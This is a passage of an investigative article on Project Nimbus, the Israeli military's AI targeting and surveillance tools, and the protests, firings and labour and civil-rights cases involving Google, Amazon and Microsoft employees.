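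The missing information about checks is not evidence in the military's favour. Amazon advises Rekognition customers to use a 99% threshold and human reviewers, but that does not show how the IDF used the software. Accuracy would also address only part of the campaign's complaint, because its members object to the surveillance of Palestinians itself, which more accurate software would make more effective.

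Truzman also notes that Rolling Stone began moving data to Amazon months before the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023, so the war did not start the transfers, although the upload for Rekognition came after the attacks. The earlier start also makes it harder to explain the whole move as an emergency measure.

He also points out that Abraham co-directed *NAZA*, a Guardian-backed documentary about Israeli surveillance and killing in Gaza, and that Davies was one of its producers. The Guardian disclosed this only in a note at the end of the article. Readers have some reason to want to see the documents themselves, but the reporters' work on the film does not show that they misread the documents.

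### Who built Lavender and Gospel

The military's use of a company's cloud does not show that the company's AI chose targets. The best-known Israeli targeting systems are Lavender and Gospel. Lavender processed information about most of Gaza's residents and listed suspected militants for the military to kill, while Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to strike. Officers told +972 and Local Call for an earlier investigation that Lavender had identified up to 37,000 Palestinians as potential targets. Hürriyet Daily News reports that commanders permitted strikes on suspected low-ranking militants even when they expected the strikes to kill 15 to 20 civilians.

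There is no good evidence that Google or Amazon built either system. In their 2024 investigation, +972 and Local Call could not confirm whether civilian firms, including cloud companies, had helped develop Lavender. The Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune (2025), called Israel's AI targeting systems "in-house". This suggests that the military developed them itself, although in-house software can include commercial parts or run on rented computers.

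The military told the Associated Press that its AI tools produce more targets faster, "but not at the expense of accuracy", and have often helped to minimise civilian casualties. It also said high-ranking officers help to examine the targets. However, according to the +972 investigation, the military eventually decided that the Lavender system was not reliable enough and used it less.

The military could also use commercial AI in its own systems without any classified data leaving its networks. Colonel Assaf Navot, a former senior army technology official who now heads Comm-IT's defence division, described bringing the "brain" of civilian cloud companies, such as their AI services, into the military's isolated systems. He did not say this had happened with Lavender or Gospel.

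Data storage can contribute to a killing even if the supplier's AI does not help choose the target. Colonel Avi Dadon, who ran the Defense Ministry's purchasing administration until 2023, told the reporters that searching for a person to "eliminate" means collecting billions of details that seem uninteresting at the time. He said the military may then have five minutes to combine them and locate the person. It cannot do this on its own servers, he said, because it constantly has to delete data it thinks it will not need.

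## Protests, dismissals and their results

Ariel Koren, a marketing manager at Google, was one of the few workers who criticised Nimbus publicly when the anonymous open letter appeared in October 2021. About a month later, by her account, Google told her that her job was moving to São Paulo, Brazil. The Forward reported that she had 17 business days to commit to the move, while Fortune (2022) reported that she had 17 days to relocate or lose her job. The São Paulo office let her work remotely, so she did not have to move.

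Koren called the order retaliation, meaning punishment for activity that the law or company policy protects. She noted that many workers had signed the petition against Nimbus, but only she and one other Google employee had spoken publicly. She complained to Google's human resources department and to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that handles complaints of unlawful treatment of workers who act together. Google said its investigation had found no retaliation, and the NLRB dismissed the case after its own investigation. Koren resigned in August 2022 with a public letter accusing Google of silencing employees who supported Palestinians.

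The timing gives some support to her suspicion, but companies do move jobs between offices, and timing alone rarely proves a motive. The NLRB's dismissal of her claim counts against it, since the NLRB is an outside agency. The dismissal means that the agency saw no case worth bringing, but it doesn't establish that Google acted for innocent reasons.

### What US law protects

American employers can usually dismiss people for any reason the law does not forbid. The law does forbid punishing workers for acting together to improve their working conditions. Bloomberg Government's *US Labor Board Gives Up Oversight of Musk’s SpaceX* explains that workers have this protection with or without a union.

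The law covers workers' collective action only if it is for their "mutual aid or protection". Ten engineers who walk out together over their pay clearly meet that condition. If they walk out together because a customer is using their software in a war, they are acting mainly for the benefit of people outside the company. The Supreme Court said in 1978 that the link between a protest and the employees' own interests can become too weak for the law to cover the protest. Workers who object to a customer therefore need to show that they were also protesting about their own working conditions, such as harassment or unfair discipline.

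Google had argued for a narrow reading of this protection in an earlier dispute with engineers who said it had fired them for organizing. Its lawyer told the NLRB that employees have no right to protest the company's clients, according to Vice's *Google Settles With Four Engineers Over Complaint It Fired Them for Organizing*. Google eventually settled with four of the engineers. Kathryn Spiers, one of those fired, had spent two years trying to get her job back and concluded that the process offered "no real recourse".

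### The dismissals of March and April 2024

On 4 March 2024, Eddie Hatfield, a 23-year-old Google Cloud engineer, interrupted a speech by Barak Regev, Google's managing director for Israel, at a New York conference promoting the Israeli tech industry. Hatfield stood up and shouted that he refused to build technology that "powers genocide, apartheid, or surveillance". Regev told the crowd that giving space to different opinions was a privilege of working at such a company. Google fired Hatfield three days later.

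Google told Perrigo (2024), for *Google Workers Revolt Over $1.2 Billion Contract With Israel*, that it fired Hatfield for disrupting a colleague's presentation at an official company event. Hatfield believes that Google wanted to make an example of him because the campaign was gaining support. He said that he had first questioned Google's leaders internally, and that his manager had told him not to let his concerns affect his work. Many employers would discipline someone for shouting down an executive at a public event, so Google's explanation is plausible even if the company also hoped to discourage others.

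Some colleagues reached the same conclusion as Hatfield. Vidana Abdel Khalek, who worked on trust and safety policy, resigned on 25 March with an email to Google's leaders about Nimbus. Members of No Tech for Apartheid told Perrigo that around 40 Google employees were closely involved in organising and that hundreds more sympathised.

The campaign held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, on 16 April. Kerr (2024), in *Google worker says the company is ‘silencing our voices’*, also lists Seattle and reports more than 100 protesters in total. In New York, protesters hung a 15-foot banner down an open staircase, then sat and played Uno. Security told them to leave or face arrest, but the police took about eight hours to arrive.

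In Sunnyvale, more than a dozen employees went up to the floor where Google Cloud head Thomas Kurian has his office. He was out and the office was open. They taped a banner inside his window telling him to drop Nimbus, and another sign called for an end to "worker retaliation". About ten people left as soon as security asked them to move to a common area. Five stayed and read their demands over a livestream, and police removed them in the evening. These details come from Legal Newsline's summary of a judge's order in the workers' later lawsuit. Police arrested the five who stayed and four of the New York protesters.

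Google began firing people the next evening and soon announced 28 dismissals. It said protesters had physically impeded colleagues' work, kept colleagues out of company facilities and refused several requests to leave. Zelda Montes, a YouTube engineer whom police had arrested in New York, received an email citing Google's code of conduct and its policy on "harassment, discrimination and retaliation".

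No Tech for Apartheid said that several of the 28 fired employees had not taken part. Google said that all 28 were "definitively involved in disruptive activity inside our buildings" and that it had livestream footage and complaints to prove it (Berger, 2024, *‘These mass, illegal firings will not stop us’*). The disagreement may partly be about what counts as involvement. Since police arrested nine people, at least 19 of those fired had left before the arrests or never joined the sit-ins. Google could count someone who handed out leaflets or left when asked as involved, while the campaign might call the same person a bystander.

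Google then fired more workers, and the organisers soon put the total at about 50. According to Claims Journal, the figure in their NLRB complaint includes people Google had put on administrative leave, so the number fired may be lower. Even 28 dismissals would have been a heavy loss for a group with about 40 close organisers, if most of those fired came from that core.

### The labour charge is still open

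The workers filed their charge with the NLRB on 29 April 2024, arguing that Google had punished them for a peaceful protest "directly and explicitly connected to their terms and conditions of work". The agency's docket, *Google, LLC* (2024), still listed the case as open in May 2026. It showed no documents after the charge, although the agency warns that its dockets leave out some actions.

A memo about Microsoft gives some idea of how the agency may see the case. In May 2024, No Tech for Apartheid and Microsoft employees launched a separate campaign, No Azure for Apartheid, named after Microsoft's cloud platform. Later that year, two employees organised a walkout, vigil and fundraiser at the company's headquarters in Redmond. Security repeatedly asked them to move to public land nearby, and Microsoft fired them after they went ahead. Hossam Nasr, who helped start the campaign, told In These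 Times for its article *AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State* that Microsoft fired him by phone the day after a vigil that October.

Lawyers at the NLRB's Division of Advice concluded in July 2026 that Microsoft had acted lawfully. According to their memo, the NLRB's *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190* (2026), the event aimed to end Microsoft's ties with Israel, raise awareness of Gaza and collect money for relief. The invitation linked to a toolkit, which linked to a petition from May with one demand about employees' safety. The lawyers found this connection to working conditions too remote. They also rejected the argument that the Israeli contracts could hurt Microsoft's reputation, then its profits and eventually its employees' pay.

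Google's former employees have a better case on this point, since the Sunnyvale signs protested against retaliation as well as Nimbus. Under *Home Depot*, a 2024 NLRB decision, the law can protect a protest if one of its aims is to improve working conditions, even if its other aims matter more. But Labor Relations Update's *When Is a Protest in the Workplace Not a Workplace Protest* (2026) notes that the agency's general counsel, Crystal Carey, wants the Board to overturn that decision. The memo also cites a federal court's view that workers cannot gain protection by "wrapping an unprotected goal in a protected one". Google could argue that the sit-ins did this. The workers would still have to defend staying for hours in an executive's office, which is harder to justify than holding a sign.

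The NLRB has also become less favourable to workers since they filed their charges. In 2025 it withdrew a memo that had promised vigorous action against retaliation, according to Holland & Knight (2025). Under President Trump, it has been far more likely to dismiss charges (Akram-Boshar, 2026, *Dismissals of Unfair Labor Practice Charges Have Surged Under Trump*). In September 2026 the Board dropped tests that had given workers some leeway for outbursts during protected activity (Law360, *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*).

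None of this settles the Google charge. Advice memos do not bind the Board, although they often indicate how it will rule, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Loosening the Reins*. In McCarter & English's *New NLRB Memo Shows Limited Labor Protections for Political Protest*, the lawyer Hugh Murray said that these cases depend heavily on their facts and that a Board under another administration could decide differently.

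### The civil rights lawsuits

Some of the fired workers have also sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids employers to punish people for opposing discrimination at work. This claim depends less on Nimbus itself. The plaintiffs say the law protected them because the sit-ins also protested against harassment of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim employees.

According to Law360's *Anderson et al v. Google LLC* (2025), Google replied that the law does not protect employees who turn the workplace into a "raucous theatre". On 18 September 2025, Judge Beth Labson Freeman, in California, allowed the Title VII claim to continue but dismissed some claims under state and city law. She said that whether the workers had behaved reasonably depended on facts the court had not yet examined.

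In July 2026, Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, allowed part of a similar suit to proceed. The plaintiff, an Arab woman named Skaf, had worked at Google since 2009 and lost her job the day after she joined the New York sit-in. Reason's *Retaliation Lawsuit Against Google by Ex-Employee Who Engaged in Anti-Israel Protests* (2026) reproduces the judge's summary of her allegations.

Skaf says Google's internal moderators left up a colleague's message that "Israel will prevail". When she posted an image with the words "Palestine will prevail", they removed it and temporarily banned her from the platform. On 12 October 2023, after the message about Israel was posted, the moderators had told employees to avoid discussing the conflict, which is apparently why they treated the two posts differently. Skaf also alleges that immediately after she complained of harassment, Google abandoned talks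 about transferring her to another job.

These are allegations, and neither judge has ruled that Google broke the law. If the cases continue, Google will probably have to hand over records of why it fired each plaintiff, which could help settle whether it fired people who had not taken part in the sit-ins.

### Dissent inside Google DeepMind

When Google bought DeepMind, its London-based AI laboratory, in 2014, the two reportedly agreed that the lab's technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes. According to Perrigo, later changes in governance left the lab bound only by Google's general AI principles, and customers can now use its models through Google Cloud. Jackie Kay, a research engineer at the lab, said in 2024 that she wanted Google to be able to revoke access if a customer used a model for surveillance or military purposes that broke international norms. The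 leaked Nimbus terms would prevent Google from revoking Israel's access on those grounds.

By 2026 Google employees were also protesting the company's work for the Pentagon. In April Google signed a contract that lets the US military use its AI for "any lawful government purpose", including planning missions and targeting weapons. More than 600 employees had petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, against it. Their petition was separate from No Tech for Apartheid's campaign over Nimbus.

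Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, objected to both contracts. She had joined in 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) describes how Liguori tried to get her colleagues to discuss Nimbus after she returned from maternity leave in August 2025. A senior manager refused to put it on the agenda of a team meeting. Liguori then shared news articles in internal channels, but says Google deleted links containing the word "genocide" under a policy against "aggressive language".

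After the Pentagon deal, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned on 20 October 2026. In her farewell letter she wrote that she no longer expected the lab's technology to have "a net positive impact on society". In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, Biddle (2026) contrasts her with researchers who have left AI companies because they fear AI might turn against humanity. Others at DeepMind shared at least some of her concerns. According to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), the BBC spoke to several workers who had recently resigned amid a backlash over military uses of Google's AI.

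Liguori spoke to the press despite a lifetime agreement not to disparage Google. She said she had always been ready to lose her job, but that the risk of being sued by Google was different. In early November a Google executive told UK staff that Google would not enforce the clause against former workers who criticise the company. Breese credits Liguori with helping to bring about the change. It helps employees who want to explain why they left, but the announcement went only to UK staff, and a promise not to enforce the clause offers less security than removing it. The change also does not protect current employees who criticise the company.

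### The Rekognition petition at Amazon

The latest protest at Amazon is a petition by another group, Amazon Worker Intifada, which started it after the Guardian's November 2026 report on the photographs uploaded for Rekognition. According to *Amazon Worker Intifada calls on company to investigate and cease facial recognition* (Saunders, 2026), the group demands that Amazon stop selling facial recognition to Israel, investigate how customers such as Israel and US immigration enforcement use Rekognition, and promise not to punish workers who discuss the report or the petition.

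The petition does not call on Amazon to give up Nimbus, so it asks for less than No Tech for Apartheid does. The leaked contract terms rule out the first demand, but they would hinder an investigation less, at least one into what Amazon's own staff knew about the project. Amazon could protect its workers' speech without involving Israel.

By 20 November, 248 workers had signed the internal petition and 548 people had signed a public one. Ahmed Shahrour, a Palestinian software engineer who helps run the group, says Amazon workers had already made such demands three times, with 500 signatures in May 2021, 300 in October 2021 and 1,700 in 2023, and that Amazon did nothing. The new petition was only days old, so its total is weak evidence that support has fallen.

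Saunders reports that Amazon fired Shahrour. Colleagues considering signing know about his case, which may explain why the demands include protection from retaliation.

Shahrour cites Amazon's 2020 moratorium on selling Rekognition to American police, which the company extended indefinitely in May 2021, as an example of successful pressure. His group points out that the moratorium covers only police departments' criminal investigations and does not apply to federal bodies such as the FBI. The moratorium shows that Amazon can stop selling a product to a type of customer. But no American police department had a contract like Nimbus, and the street protests of 2020 put far greater pressure on Amazon than a few hundred signatures.

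### What the protests have changed

The campaign has so far failed to win its main demand. Google and Amazon still hold the Nimbus contract five years after the campaign began, and Google has taken on more military work in that time, including the Pentagon deal.

The campaign's effect on recruitment is harder to judge. In June 2024 it announced that more than 1,100 students and young workers in science and technology, from over 120 universities, had pledged not to take jobs or internships at either company until it leaves Nimbus. Students with no offer from Google or Amazon give up nothing by signing. The pledge would start to affect recruitment if people the companies wanted to hire turned them down, but the number of signatures doesn't measure how often that has happened. Both companies also attract far more applicants than they can employ.

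Microsoft went further than Google or Amazon in September 2025, when it cut off some services to an Israeli military unit. The No Azure for Apartheid campaign, which No Tech for Apartheid had helped to launch, had been demanding an end to Microsoft's Israeli contracts since May 2024, so activists can reasonably claim some of the credit.

The order of events suggests that press disclosure mattered more than the protests. The petition and the Redmond protest had not led Microsoft to cut off any service by the summer of 2025. On 6 August the Guardian reported on the unit's store of intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft announced a review nine days later and acted the following month. Its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had examined the newspaper's allegations. Reporters, unlike the protesters, had been able to identify a specific use of Microsoft's products that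 the company could check against its own rules.

Protest may still have affected how Microsoft responded. Workers demonstrated at its headquarters that August, which made the report harder to ignore. Such investigations also depend on people willing to talk, and some sources for +972 Magazine's 2024 investigation worked at the cloud companies. Employees who have spent a year arguing about a contract may be more willing to speak to a reporter, although there is no evidence that protesters provided the information for the Microsoft story.

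Even so, Microsoft kept its other business with the Israeli military, which reportedly planned to move the phone calls to Amazon's cloud.
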